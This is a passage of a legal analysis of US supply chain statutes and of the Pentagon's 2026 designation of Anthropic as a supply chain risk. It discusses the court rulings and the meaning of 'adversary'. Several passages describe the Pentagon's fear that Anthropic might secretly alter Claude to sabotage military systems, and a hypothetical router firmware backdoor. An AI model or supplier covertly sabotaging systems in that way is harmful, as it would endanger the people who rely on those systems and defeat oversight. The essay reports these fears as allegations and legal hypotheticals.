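|---|---|---|
| Advice inside the agency | Consult procurement or other relevant officials | Obtain a joint recommendation from the chief acquisition officer and the chief information officer, and consult the chief information security officer |
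| Response from the supplier | The statute does not require one | Notify the supplier and allow it 30 days to respond |
| Written determination | Find that the action is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Make the same two findings, and state which procurement or class of procurements the decision covers |
| Notice to Congress | Summarize the risk assessment and the basis for the decision, including the less intrusive measures considered | Provide similar summaries and the joint recommendation |
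| Urgent cases | No separate procedure | Act first and complete the delayed steps as soon as practicable |
| Later review | The statute does not require one | Review each determination every year |

Section 3252 was stricter before the 2024 amendment. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the Pentagon's chief information officer had to recommend an exclusion jointly, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security. The acquisition under secretary also had to agree with the final determination. Congress replaced these requirements with a duty to consult "procurement or other relevant officials" and removed a rule that kept the decision at a senior level. However, the California court notes that the Pentagon's regulations still require a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary.

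The amendment did not change section 4713, so the two laws now have quite different procedures. Under section 4713, an agency head may delegate the decision only to an official no more than one level below the Deputy Secretary. The notice to the supplier must describe the information behind the recommendation, as far as national security and law enforcement interests allow.

The urgent procedure lets an agency head postpone the notices to the supplier and to Congress if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The agency must still make the written determination first, and must use the power within 60 days of making it. It must tell Congress within seven days of acting. It must also promptly consider the supplier's response and change the determination if appropriate. According to the California court, the Pentagon conceded procedural errors under section 3252. Anthropic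 alleged in the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had also violated section 4713's procedures.

### Government-wide orders under the same act

Hegseth's decision under section 4713 concerned the Pentagon's own purchases. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), describes the decision as a finding that procuring AI goods or services from Anthropic presents a supply chain risk. Other agencies did not have to follow the decision. They stopped using Claude after the President's post, which did not rely on FASCSA's procedures.

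Wider bans under FASCSA require an exclusion or removal order under section 1323, which the Federal Acquisition Security Council must first recommend. An official from the White House budget office leads the council, which includes representatives of the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security, the intelligence community and other agencies. The council must discuss less intrusive measures in its recommendation and, where practicable, tell the supplier what steps could lead the council to withdraw it.

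Each of the three officials who can then issue an order covers a different part of the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security covers civilian agencies. The Secretary of Defense covers the Pentagon and most national security systems. The Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence community and systems that handle sensitive compartmented information. If all three ban a supplier, the ban applies across the government, and the General Services Administration must help remove the supplier from central purchasing contracts. No official issued such an order against Anthropic.

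The U.S. Code applies section 4713's definition of supply chain risk to these orders, so they too can address a risk from "any person." The actions listed in section 4713 concern only procurement, unlike removal orders, but an agency does not normally need special authority to stop using its own software.

### A router with a hidden access route

Suppose US intelligence agencies suspect a router manufacturer of shipping firmware, the software built into a device, with a backdoor for a hostile country's intelligence service. A contractor plans to install the routers in two Pentagon networks, one that carries orders to military units and one that connects unclassified office computers. Congress had this kind of threat in mind. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs quoted a 2012 House report warning that malicious implants in Chinese-made telecommunications components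 could let Beijing shut down critical national security systems during a crisis.

Under section 3252, the Secretary would first have to identify an adversary that might exploit the routers, and a hostile intelligence service is an adversary on any reading of the word. The Secretary would not have to find that the manufacturer was an adversary, or even that its managers knew about the access route, since the service might have recruited one engineer. Under section 4713, it would be enough that some person might exploit the routers. But if officials knew only that the manufacturer had a foreign owner, they could not exclude it under section 4713.

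Next, officials would need reason to believe that someone might commit one of the listed acts. Adding a hidden access route for espionage would qualify, because it maliciously introduces an unwanted function. An engineer who left a test account in the firmware by mistake would not have acted maliciously, but officials could still rely on the risk that the intelligence service might use the account to subvert the network or manipulate the routers. Under section 4713, they could also cite the risk that the service would extract data.

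Which statutes cover the routers depends on the network. The network that carries military orders is a covered system, and the routers are covered items of supply because altered firmware could compromise it, so both statutes apply. The office network is not a national security system, so the Secretary could not use section 3252 to keep the routers out of it. He could use section 4713, which covers the routers as telecommunications equipment in either network.

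The harmful purpose would be easy to establish. The foreign service might use the access route to watch military communications or shut down the network during a conflict, and both definitions cover surveillance and disruption. The service might instead want only to alter a few messages in transit, leaving the routers working normally. Section 4713 expressly covers manipulating transmitted information. Under section 3252, officials would have to explain how the altered messages degraded the network's use or operation, which should not be difficult if the messages were military orders.

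The Secretary would then need a procurement in which he could act. If the contract already had a clause on supply chain risk, he could direct the contractor not to buy the routers from the manufacturer. Section 3252 would require him to consult the relevant officials and determine in writing that the exclusion was necessary. He would also have to conclude that milder measures, such as inspecting the firmware or installing a clean version, were not reasonably available. After notifying the congressional committees, he could exclude the manufacturer from the military network. The statute would not require him to hear from the manufacturer first.

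To exclude the routers from both networks under section 4713, the Secretary would also need the joint recommendation, and the manufacturer would normally have 30 days to respond. It might offer its source code for inspection or show that the suspicious function was harmless. If officials feared that the warning would prompt the foreign service to use its access immediately, the Secretary could invoke the urgent procedure, exclude the manufacturer and consider its response afterward. The exclusion would apply only to the Pentagon's purchases. If the Treasury used the same routers, the Treasury Secretary would have to make a separate determination, or Homeland Security could issue a wider order after a recommendation from the council.

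## How far a ban on a supplier may reach

The government's orders against Anthropic varied widely in scope. Sections 3252 and 4713 concern purchases by particular agencies, so the President's order to the whole government and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic needed other legal authority.

### The President's order to every agency

A President's order must rest on the Constitution or an act of Congress, as the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952. President Truman had ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court found that neither a statute nor the President's constitutional powers allowed the seizure, and it stopped the Commerce Secretary from carrying out the order.

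Anthropic made the same kind of argument against the President's post. It cited four procurement provisions as examples of how Congress regulates exclusion from federal contracting, and it pointed to Congress's control over spending. It argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution let the President order every agency to stop using one company's products. As in *Youngstown*, it asked the court to stop the agencies from carrying out the order and did not sue the President himself.

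The California court rejected this claim, relying largely on *Dalton v. Specter*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision. The challengers in *Dalton* argued that the President had approved closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard based on recommendations that violated the base-closing law. The Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds his statutory authority does not violate the Constitution for that reason alone. Otherwise, any disagreement about the limits of a statute could become a constitutional case.

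Judge Lin noted that Anthropic was not suing over a violation of any particular procurement statute and had mentioned the four provisions and the spending power only in passing. That was not enough to show that the President had clearly exceeded "any background constitutional authority" to issue the order.

The ruling was about what Anthropic had proved. Judge Lin did not identify a statute that authorized the post or hold that the Constitution authorized it. *Dalton* was also arguably the wrong comparison, because in that case the Supreme Court distinguished *Youngstown* on the ground that the government had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, made a similar point at the July 30 hearing. As paraphrased in Parloff's (2026) live account, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, he told Judge Lin that the President's post concededly exercised no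 statutory authority, and that it could not be right for such an order to escape review.

Even on that view, Anthropic would have had to show that the Constitution gave the President no such power. That is harder to show here than in *Youngstown*, because Truman took over private property, while President Trump told his own agencies which products to stop using. Supervising agencies is an ordinary part of a President's job. A permanent ban that bypasses Congress's rules on excluding contractors may well go beyond supervision, but Anthropic needed a fuller argument to show it.

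The same ruling held that the post was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and denied the company due process, so Anthropic did not need the separation-of-powers claim to defeat the post.

### The agencies that carried it out

Anthropic also challenged what the agencies did in response to the post. Under the APA, 5 U.S.C. 558(b), an agency may impose a sanction or issue an order only within the jurisdiction Congress has delegated to it and "as authorized by law."

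The agencies replied that they were engaged in "internal IT housekeeping." They argued that choosing among optional AI models was neither a sanction nor an order, and that it was not a final decision a court can review. At the July hearing, Justice Department lawyer James Harlow said several agencies had no direct contract with Anthropic. According to Parloff, he said they used Claude through cloud providers that offered many other products.

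Judge Lin disagreed because of the circumstances. Most of the agencies that lost on this claim had acted within hours of the President's post, and agency after agency stated that it was implementing his order:

- Internal messages at the State Department contained instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP," citing the President.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model because its use was "strictly prohibited."
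- The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

In her view, these decisions had immediate legal effects because Anthropic lost each agency as a client and could not seek new business from it.

Anthropic won this claim against nine agencies: the Pentagon, the Treasury, the State Department, the Energy Department, Homeland Security, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The Pentagon had relied on the Hegseth post and the designation, and the other eight had relied on the President's post.

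The claim failed against Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA. All five had taken steps to comply with the President's post, but the record did not show that they had made final decisions. Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended access to Claude only "until further guidance is received." Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against four other defendants, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board.

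The agencies that lost are hard to distinguish clearly from the five that won. The SEC instructed staff to make Claude inaccessible to everyone, which looks much like the Office of Personnel Management's decision to block it. The California court's ruling does not compare the agencies one by one. The results may differ because some agencies' documents recorded a settled decision more clearly than others did.

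Anthropic won against the nine agencies, but the ruling gives little direct support to its claim that they lacked statutory authority. Judge Lin held that the agencies' orders were not "authorized by law" because they violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She did not hold that an agency needs a special statute to stop using a product. The ruling expressly leaves agencies free to end their contracts lawfully, and the Treasury could still replace Claude because a competitor's model was cheaper or better.

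### The ban on all business with military contractors

Neither procurement statute lets the Secretary bar every military contractor, supplier or partner from all business with Anthropic, as the Hegseth post did. Just Security's *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean*, written before the Pentagon sent its letters, describes section 3252 as "a procurement authority, not a sanctions authority." The Secretary cannot use it to make a defense contractor sell its shares in Anthropic or stop buying Anthropic's products for internal use. Section 4713 has the same basic limit, since all four of its powers concern who may take part in a government purchase.

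The government conceded in the California case that the ban had no statutory basis, and it did not try to defend the ban as lawful. At the July hearing, Harlow said, in Parloff's paraphrase, that the Secretary had no legal authority beyond the statute's covered procurement actions.

The government argued instead that there was no ban for the court to set aside. Under the APA, courts generally review only "final agency action." The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that such an action must complete the agency's decision-making and must also determine rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. The government argued that Hegseth so plainly lacked the power to impose this ban that the court should assume he had not meant what he wrote.

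This argument has some merit. An official cannot create a legal duty just by announcing one, and a contractor accused of ignoring the post would have had a strong defense. The formal letters that followed were also much narrower than the post.

The California court nevertheless found that the ban met both parts of the test. Hegseth was the head of the department, he made the ban effective immediately, and he called his decision "final." The government conceded in its brief that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action." The ban also had legal consequences, because any company that did business with both Anthropic and the Pentagon after the post was violating the order. The Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have punished a violator by quietly declining to give it another contract, without bringing a case in which the contractor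 could raise its defense.

The informality of a social media post did not change the result. Judge Lin compared the post to a press release in which the Environmental Protection Agency said it would not consider certain studies on human subjects when evaluating pesticides. The D.C. Circuit reviewed that press release in 2003 because it set a binding rule. She also noted that, under the government's reasoning, an official's lack of authority would keep his order from being final, so courts could not review the orders that most clearly exceed a statute.

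The Pentagon's later conduct weakened its argument. It never withdrew the ban. At a hearing in March, its lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against the ban and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed." In July, five months after the post, Harlow suggested that the court could send the matter back so that Hegseth could clarify whether the ban existed, which contractors could hardly have been expected to know.

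Many companies took the ban seriously. Several law firms sent clients alerts suggesting that Pentagon contractors might be wise to reevaluate their relationship with Anthropic. TechNet and the other trade groups said their members did not know how the ban applied to cloud platforms, which may offer Claude alongside dozens of other models. If such a platform counted as a military "partner," its operator could not tell whether it had to stop offering Claude even to customers with no connection to the government.

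Judge Lin called it "a close call" whether Hegseth's other command, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, was also a final action. She left the question undecided because she found the designation unlawful whether or not the post and the formal documents counted as a single action.

### What the statutes allow the Pentagon to exclude

The exclusion under section 3252 is far narrower than the ban in the post. According to Mayer Brown (2026), Hegseth's notice applied to all Pentagon procurements subject to the department's supply chain rules. It covered all of Anthropic's qualifying products and services, not just Claude.

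Those rules are limited to covered systems and covered items of supply, and their definition of information technology narrows the exclusion further. Equipment counts as information technology if the Pentagon uses it directly, or if a contractor uses it under a contract that requires that equipment or requires using it to a significant extent to perform a service or furnish a product. Equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract" does not count, so the exclusion does not reach tools that a contractor uses by preference and not because the contract requires them.

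The Justice Department took a similarly narrow view in court. The law firm Wiley, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), summarizes what it told the California court in its briefs and at the March hearing:

- The section 3252 designation does not apply to a project unless Anthropic is a formal subcontractor on it.
- Pentagon contractors may use Claude for other customers, including other federal agencies.
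- A contractor may use Claude under a general license as a tool for writing software, even when the software is for a national security system.

The Pentagon could still tell contractors not to write such software with Claude, but the section 3252 designation would not be the basis for that instruction.

These statements went further in Anthropic's favor than the company's own public position. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the designation could extend only to "the use of Claude as part of Department of War contracts." On that description, the designation would arguably have covered writing weapons software with Claude, but the Justice Department accepted that it did not.

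Section 4713 is not confined to national security systems. According to TechNet, the Pentagon's determination under it applied to all of Anthropic's products and all Pentagon procurements. The trade groups objected that the statute allows exclusion only from "a single covered procurement or a class of covered procurements." If a class can include everything the Pentagon buys, the word "class" hardly limits the Secretary. But the statute sets no maximum size for a class. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the D.C. Circuit's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act. The determination therefore remains in full effect.

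Even a ban this broad reaches only work done under Pentagon contracts. The government told the D.C. Circuit that the determination "merely" keeps Anthropic's software from being used to perform those contracts. TechNet disputed the word "merely," because performing a contract can include every tool a company uses to build what it delivers. On this reading, a contractor has to ask whether Claude is "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract."

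The trade groups supported that reading by citing standard contract clauses that cover anything a contractor uses to perform a contract. Those clauses appear to have been written for government-wide orders under section 1323, and no official has issued such an order against Anthropic, so the trade groups may have been wrong to rely on them. But the government's description also depends on use in performing a contract, so the practical result could be much the same.

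### The order to remove Anthropic's products

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, implemented the exclusion through her removal memorandum, which the California court dates to March 5 and TechNet to March 6. The memorandum required Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products from their own systems within 180 days. They also had to remove the products from the lists and marketplaces that the Pentagon uses to buy technology.

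The memorandum also applied to contractors. Officials had to write the restriction into "all current and future contracts" and notify contractors within 30 days. Contractors then had to confirm their compliance in writing within the 180 days. Only Davies could grant a temporary exemption, and the component requesting it had to show that it had no workable alternative.

These instructions need different kinds of legal authority. The Pentagon does not normally need a special statute to remove a supplier's products from its own computers, but it needs a legal basis to change existing contracts because contractors have rights under them. Section 3252 could provide that basis only for contracts involving covered systems. To change an ordinary office contract, the Pentagon would have to rely on section 4713, on a right already in the contract, or on the contractor's agreement. It has more freedom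 with future contracts, since it can usually specify what it wants to buy.

In practice, contractors had less time than the memorandum suggested. TechNet reported that the Pentagon wanted TechNet members to start complying within days or weeks, but some members expected to need at least six months to replace Claude. Harlow said in July that the Pentagon itself would finish removing the products by September 30, about a month after the 180 days ran out.

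### Four uses of Claude

The table shows how the two statutes apply to four common situations, assuming each designation is otherwise valid. It covers only the Pentagon's March designations. An agency or contractor may still choose to stop using Claude for other reasons.

| Use of Claude | Excluded under section 3252? | Excluded under section 4713? |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor runs its own payroll with it | No | Probably not, unless payroll is part of the contract work |
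| A contractor writes weapons software with it under a general license | No, according to the Justice Department | Probably yes |
| A contractor supplies it inside a command system | Yes | Yes |
| A civilian agency uses it for its own work | No | No, unless that agency makes its own determination |

If a missile manufacturer uses Claude to check its employees' pay, section 3252 does not apply, because the Pentagon is not buying the payroll system and the missile contract does not require Claude. The section would not apply even if the Pentagon hired the company to run a payroll system for civilian staff. As Just Security notes, the definition of a covered system excludes routine business applications and names payroll as an example.

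Section 4713 has no exception for payroll. If a company had a contract to process the Pentagon's payroll, using Claude for that work would be part of performing the contract, so the exclusion would apply. A contractor's own payroll normally falls outside the exclusion, but some cases are borderline. For example, some contracts reimburse a company for its labor costs, so it must record the hours its employees spend on the Pentagon's project. A company that uses Claude to prepare those records is arguably using it to perform the contract, so a cautious contractor would probably use something else.

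**Weapons software.** Suppose the manufacturer's engineers use Claude to write guidance software, under the same license that any business can buy. Anthropic has no subcontract for the missile, and the Pentagon receives the manufacturer's code, not Claude. The Justice Department accepted that section 3252 does not cover this use. The section would probably apply if the contract specified that the engineers use Claude, because Claude would then be equipment that the contract requires.

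This concession is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fear that Anthropic might secretly corrupt its models. A corrupted model could insert a flaw into guidance software just as it could misbehave inside a command system. The statute leaves this gap because it is designed to control who supplies a system and does not regulate every tool a supplier uses.

Section 4713 probably fills this gap, since the engineers are using Claude to do the work the Pentagon is paying for. They would have to stop using it, but a ban on using Anthropic's products in future work does not obviously require a contractor to rewrite code that Claude has already written. TechNet explained that companies often cannot tell which lines came from Claude, and cannot cleanly remove them once they are part of a larger program.

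A contractor might instead build Claude into software that helps officers direct military units. Claude would then be a covered item of supply, so section 3252 allows the Secretary to exclude it. Section 4713 does too, because the contractor would deliver Claude as part of what the Pentagon buys.

The only real uncertainty is whether the supply route matters. The Pentagon has mostly obtained Claude through Anthropic's partner companies. If the contractor bought access from a cloud provider, Anthropic might have no subcontract with the contractor. A literal reading of the Justice Department's statement about formal subcontractors would put this arrangement outside the section 3252 designation. But the regulation applies to what goes into the system, and Claude would be in the system whoever sold it. A court would probably be reluctant to let a contractor avoid the exclusion by adding a middleman.

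Neither designation applies if a civilian agency such as the Treasury uses Claude to summarize public comments on a proposed rule. The California court emphasized that section 3252 does not let the Secretary of Defense exclude a company from serving other agencies. The Treasury would have to make its own determination to exclude Anthropic under section 4713.

A company that works for both the Pentagon and a civilian agency could likewise keep using Claude for the civilian agency. At least one of Anthropic's partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, instead switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, though neither of the Pentagon's designations required the switch.

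## Whether a US company can be an "adversary"

Section 3252 applies only where "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a covered system, and Congress never defined the word. If an adversary has to be foreign, the section 3252 designation fails, because the Pentagon's theory was that Anthropic itself might do the damage. If the word covers anyone hostile to the United States, an American company can qualify, but only if it is hostile. Section 4713 doesn't raise this question because it refers to "any person."

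Three days after the Hegseth post, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) argued for the foreign reading in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*. In their view, Congress wrote section 3252 to deal with foreign threats and never contemplated its use against a domestic company in a contract dispute. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

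Anthropic's known foreign ties would probably not have supported the designation on that reading. Endrias and Rozenshtein describe the investments by sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as passive stakes from allied nations. According to the disclosure statement in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, Amazon's cloud business and Google are the only publicly held companies that own 10 percent or more of Anthropic's stock.

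Some of the arguments that an "adversary" must be foreign show only that it must be hostile. Judge Lin's discussion of the definition in the August ruling does not mention any government argument about what the word means, so most replies to these arguments have to come from the statute itself.

### The ordinary and legal senses of the word

In everyday English an adversary is an opponent. Merriam-Webster defines the word by opposition or resistance and does not mention nationality. Lawyers use it for the other side in a lawsuit, and bankruptcy courts call a lawsuit within a bankruptcy case an "adversary proceeding." Neither sense suggests that an adversary must be foreign.

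But neither sense can be quite what Congress meant. If "adversary" covered any opponent in a lawsuit, Anthropic would have become one by suing the Pentagon. If it covered anyone who resists what the government wants, it would include every supplier negotiating a price.

Endrias and Rozenshtein read "adversary" together with the verbs that follow it: "sabotage," "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and "subvert." They argue that in this context the word "connotes an entity acting with hostile intent against the supply chain." Courts often use neighboring words to narrow a broad one, and the inference is good here. However, it narrows the word by intent, not nationality, since an American can also sabotage a weapons system.

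### "Foreign adversary" in other laws

Other national security laws often refer to a "foreign adversary." The Commerce Department's technology supply chain rules use the phrase, as does the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. One could argue that "adversary" has become shorthand in this field for a hostile foreign power or someone working for one.

One reply is that Congress left "foreign" out of section 3252 but included it in other laws, where the word would be redundant if every adversary were already foreign. Congress also had suitable wording long before 2011, since the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 refers to a "foreign power" and its agents, who can be Americans.

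An argument from a missing word is strongest when the same Congress wrote both provisions, but different Congresses wrote these. "Foreign adversary" became a common phrase in supply chain law only around 2019. The Senate committee that drafted section 3252 had taken its definition from the Pentagon, so the omission of "foreign" may not have been deliberate. The December 2024 amendment supports the argument a little more, because Congress revised section 3252 only months after passing the TikTok law and still did not add "foreign." However, the changes concerned procedure, and Congress may not have considered the point.

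### The Pentagon's 2012 instruction

The California court noted that the Pentagon's instruction of November 2012 attributed the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." The instruction is useful evidence of the statute's meaning because the Pentagon supplied the statute's definition and wrote the instruction less than two years after the law passed. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but they may still give weight to one written soon after the law passed.

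The phrase helps Anthropic less than it first appears to, because only the first item on the list is necessarily foreign. Federal law recognizes domestic terrorism, and "other hostile elements" has no geographic limit. But courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to the items before it. Foreign spies and terrorists both want to harm the United States, so "other hostile elements" would cover an American saboteur but not a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon on terms the Pentagon dislikes.

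The Senate committee's report on section 3252 also does not show that foreign threats were the committee's only concern, though they were probably its main one. Endrias and Rozenshtein say the legislative history "points exclusively to foreign threats," citing the committee's concern about globalization, but the committee did not limit its warning about suppliers to foreign ones.

### The missing hearing

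Section 4713 normally requires the Pentagon to hear from a company before excluding it, but Section 3252 does not. Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that Congress would not have given fewer protections under a statute that reached more companies, including American ones with constitutional rights. They say the shorter procedure makes sense only if Congress expected the Pentagon to use it against foreign adversaries. They add that courts prefer to read an unclear statute in a way that avoids constitutional problems, and that excluding American companies without hearing from them first would create one.

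However, Section 4713 came eight years after the other procedure, so its hearing requirement is weak evidence of what Congress assumed in 2011.

A more serious difficulty is that the company excluded under section 3252 need not be the adversary. Even if "adversary" means only foreign enemies, the Pentagon can therefore exclude some American companies without a statutory hearing. Reading the word that way would make the constitutional problem less frequent but would not remove it, and a court can handle the remaining cases by requiring a hearing under the Constitution.

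### The argument from novelty

Endrias and Rozenshtein also rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency power of great economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a law allowing the President to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three justices on this point, treated the lack of historical precedent for the claimed power as a "telling indication" that the law did not grant it. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have used section 3252 against a domestic company before. Anthropic cited the tariff decision in its D.C. Circuit brief.

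The comparison is a stronger argument against the Hegseth post than against the designation. A ban on all business between military contractors and one of the country's leading AI companies arguably raises a major question. Excluding that company from national security systems is a much smaller step, and one the statute expressly describes. Also, only three justices joined the passage on precedent.

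Together, these arguments make a good case that an adversary must be hostile to the United States, but a much weaker case that it must be foreign.

### What the California court decided

Judge Lin did not rule out labeling an American company an adversary. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March, she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could label an American company "a potential adversary and saboteur" for "expressing disagreement with the government." Her objection was to the reason for the label. The same order describes the designation as directed "principally" at foreign intelligence agencies, terrorists and other hostile actors, which leaves room for exceptions.

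In its more precise August ruling, the California court held that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition in section 3252. Judge Lin wrote that an IT vendor "does not become a potential adversary" just by questioning the Pentagon or refusing to give way on contract terms, even if the Pentagon comes to doubt its trustworthiness. She found no articulable basis to suspect that Anthropic would commit covert sabotage. If every American company were exempt, she could have ruled on Anthropic's place of incorporation alone, without examining the evidence.

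Her discussion of due process also suggests that an adversary can be domestic. She accepted that many section 3252 designations will be constitutional without a prior hearing because the government has shown urgency, the target is a foreign actor without due process rights, or the target is "a hostile party" that does little business with the government. She would not have needed to mention hostile parties separately if all targets were foreign. She also wrote that hostile actors generally lack due process rights "or would be unlikely to take advantage of them," and the latter would fit a domestic saboteur who wanted to avoid attention.

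The court decided only that hard bargaining, questions and public criticism do not make a company an adversary, which was enough to decide the case. It did not define "adversary" or hold that a US company can never be one, so the Pentagon can still argue in a future case that a different American company is an adversary.

### "Any person" in section 4713

Anthropic had a harder task in the D.C. Circuit, because an American corporation is plainly a "person." The company does not appear to have argued otherwise, and its brief cites the Oxford English Dictionary for "malice," "manipulation" and "sabotage," but not for "person." Anthropic instead argued for a narrower reading based on the statute's purpose and verbs, describing the law as designed to stop "intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors."

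CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the argument, from Anthropic's March request to suspend the designation. (CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is one of the trade groups that supported Anthropic in court.) Anthropic pointed to the Senate report's phrase "[h]ostile nation states and other bad actors" and called itself "an American company committed to U.S. national security without ties to foreign adversaries." The words "other bad actors" are weak support for limiting the statute to foreign actors, since they extend it beyond hostile states, but they do support the narrower claim that the actor has to be bad.

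At the oral argument in May, two judges focused more on Claude than on its maker. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable," and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box." But an AI model is not a legal person. If Claude malfunctioned, nobody would have sabotaged or manipulated anything, so unpredictability alone would not satisfy the definition.

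*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a passage in which Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared that "Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing national security functions. The majority treated Anthropic as both the excluded supplier and the person who might act. Katsas's opinion quotes the statute's reference to "any person," and the majority did not have to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary because the word "adversary" does not appear in the definition. As CCIA describes the ruling, the majority also found that the listed acts do not require a bad motive.

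Judge Henderson's dissent would have limited the statute to "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." This limit comes close to restoring the idea of an adversary, but it would still cover nefarious Americans because it does not depend on nationality. According to CCIA, the majority and the dissent disagreed about motive and deception, not about whether the law applies to American companies.

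Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe different threats. That criticism is fair if the dispute is about motive, but it has less force on who is covered, because "any person" is also Congress's wording, and the Senate committee discussed non-state actors and corporate espionage as well as foreign governments. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted in late November that the court probably would.

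Courts often presume that different words in related statutes have different meanings. Under that presumption, "any person" in section 4713 should cover more than "an adversary" in section 3252, which hurts Anthropic under section 4713 and helps it under section 3252. The two rulings do not conflict on this point.

### Four American suppliers

The table shows where the readings differ for four hypothetical American companies. It covers only whether someone in each case counts as the kind of actor the statute describes. Officials would still have to show a risk of the listed acts.

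| Company | "Adversary" means a foreign enemy | "Adversary" means anyone hostile to the US | "Adversary" means any opponent | "Any person" (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service secretly runs it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its founder vows to disable military systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is loyal but employs one disloyal engineer | Only if the engineer works for a foreign enemy | Yes, if the engineer means to harm the US | Yes | Yes |
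| It bargains hard over contract terms | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a foreign intelligence service secretly controls a software company incorporated in Delaware. Every reading covers this case, because the service is a foreign enemy even though the company is legally American. If all American companies were exempt, the service could avoid section 3252 by incorporating its supplier in the United States. The foreign reading is therefore plausible only if it restricts who might do the damage, not where the supplier is based.

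The foreign reading is hardest to defend when applied to the founder who vows to disable military systems. Suppose he is an American with no foreign contacts, and his company supplies software for missile launchers. Sabotage is the first act listed in section 3252, yet on the foreign reading the Pentagon could not use the section against him. It could prosecute him if he broke the law, or suspend his company from federal contracting. But the ordinary rule against subcontracting with a suspended company, which the California court quotes, has an exception for commercial off-the-shelf products, so his software might still reach the launchers through another contractor. It is hard to believe Congress wanted that result. Judge Lin's reasoning would not require that result, because a vow to disable weapons provides the basis for suspicion that she found missing in Anthropic's case.

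If "adversary" means only a foreign adversary, the disloyal engineer is working for one when a foreign service pays him to plant a backdoor, but not when he plants it because he hates the US military, even though the danger is the same. Reading "adversary" to mean anyone hostile to the United States covers both situations, and so does "any person." The Pentagon doesn't have to accuse the company of disloyalty in either situation. But it did accuse Anthropic, calling the company "a hostile party" in the Michael memorandum, so the designation depended on the company's own intentions in a way that many supply chain cases would not.

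A company that bargains hard is an "adversary" only if the word means any opponent. That reading would remove almost every limit on whom the Pentagon could designate, a result Judge Lin rejected. Section 4713 uses the word "person," which covers every supplier, so a company can't avoid exclusion under that section by showing that it isn't an adversary. Whether officials can exclude it depends entirely on what they fear it will do.

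## Whether contract limits and distrust amount to a risk of sabotage

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would hold it to the usage limits and that the company might secretly alter Claude. Assuming for now that the Pentagon's account of the facts is correct, the legal question is whether the two statutes cover such conduct. Both clearly cover secret alteration if officials have reason to expect it. But suppliers often openly refuse to allow certain uses of their products, and the judges disagree about whether that can be a supply chain risk.

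### How the Michael memorandum gets from usage limits to sabotage

Michael began with the contract. According to the California court, he wrote that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by insisting on "unreasonably restrictive terms" that were stricter than the law's own limits. He thought this alone met section 3252's definition of supply chain risk.

He then described how a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an "unacceptable national security threat":

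1. Anthropic insisted on terms that would restrict the Pentagon more than the law does.
2. It asked for a role in approving operational decisions.
3. It used the negotiations for its own publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
4. During active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that the existing terms clearly allowed.

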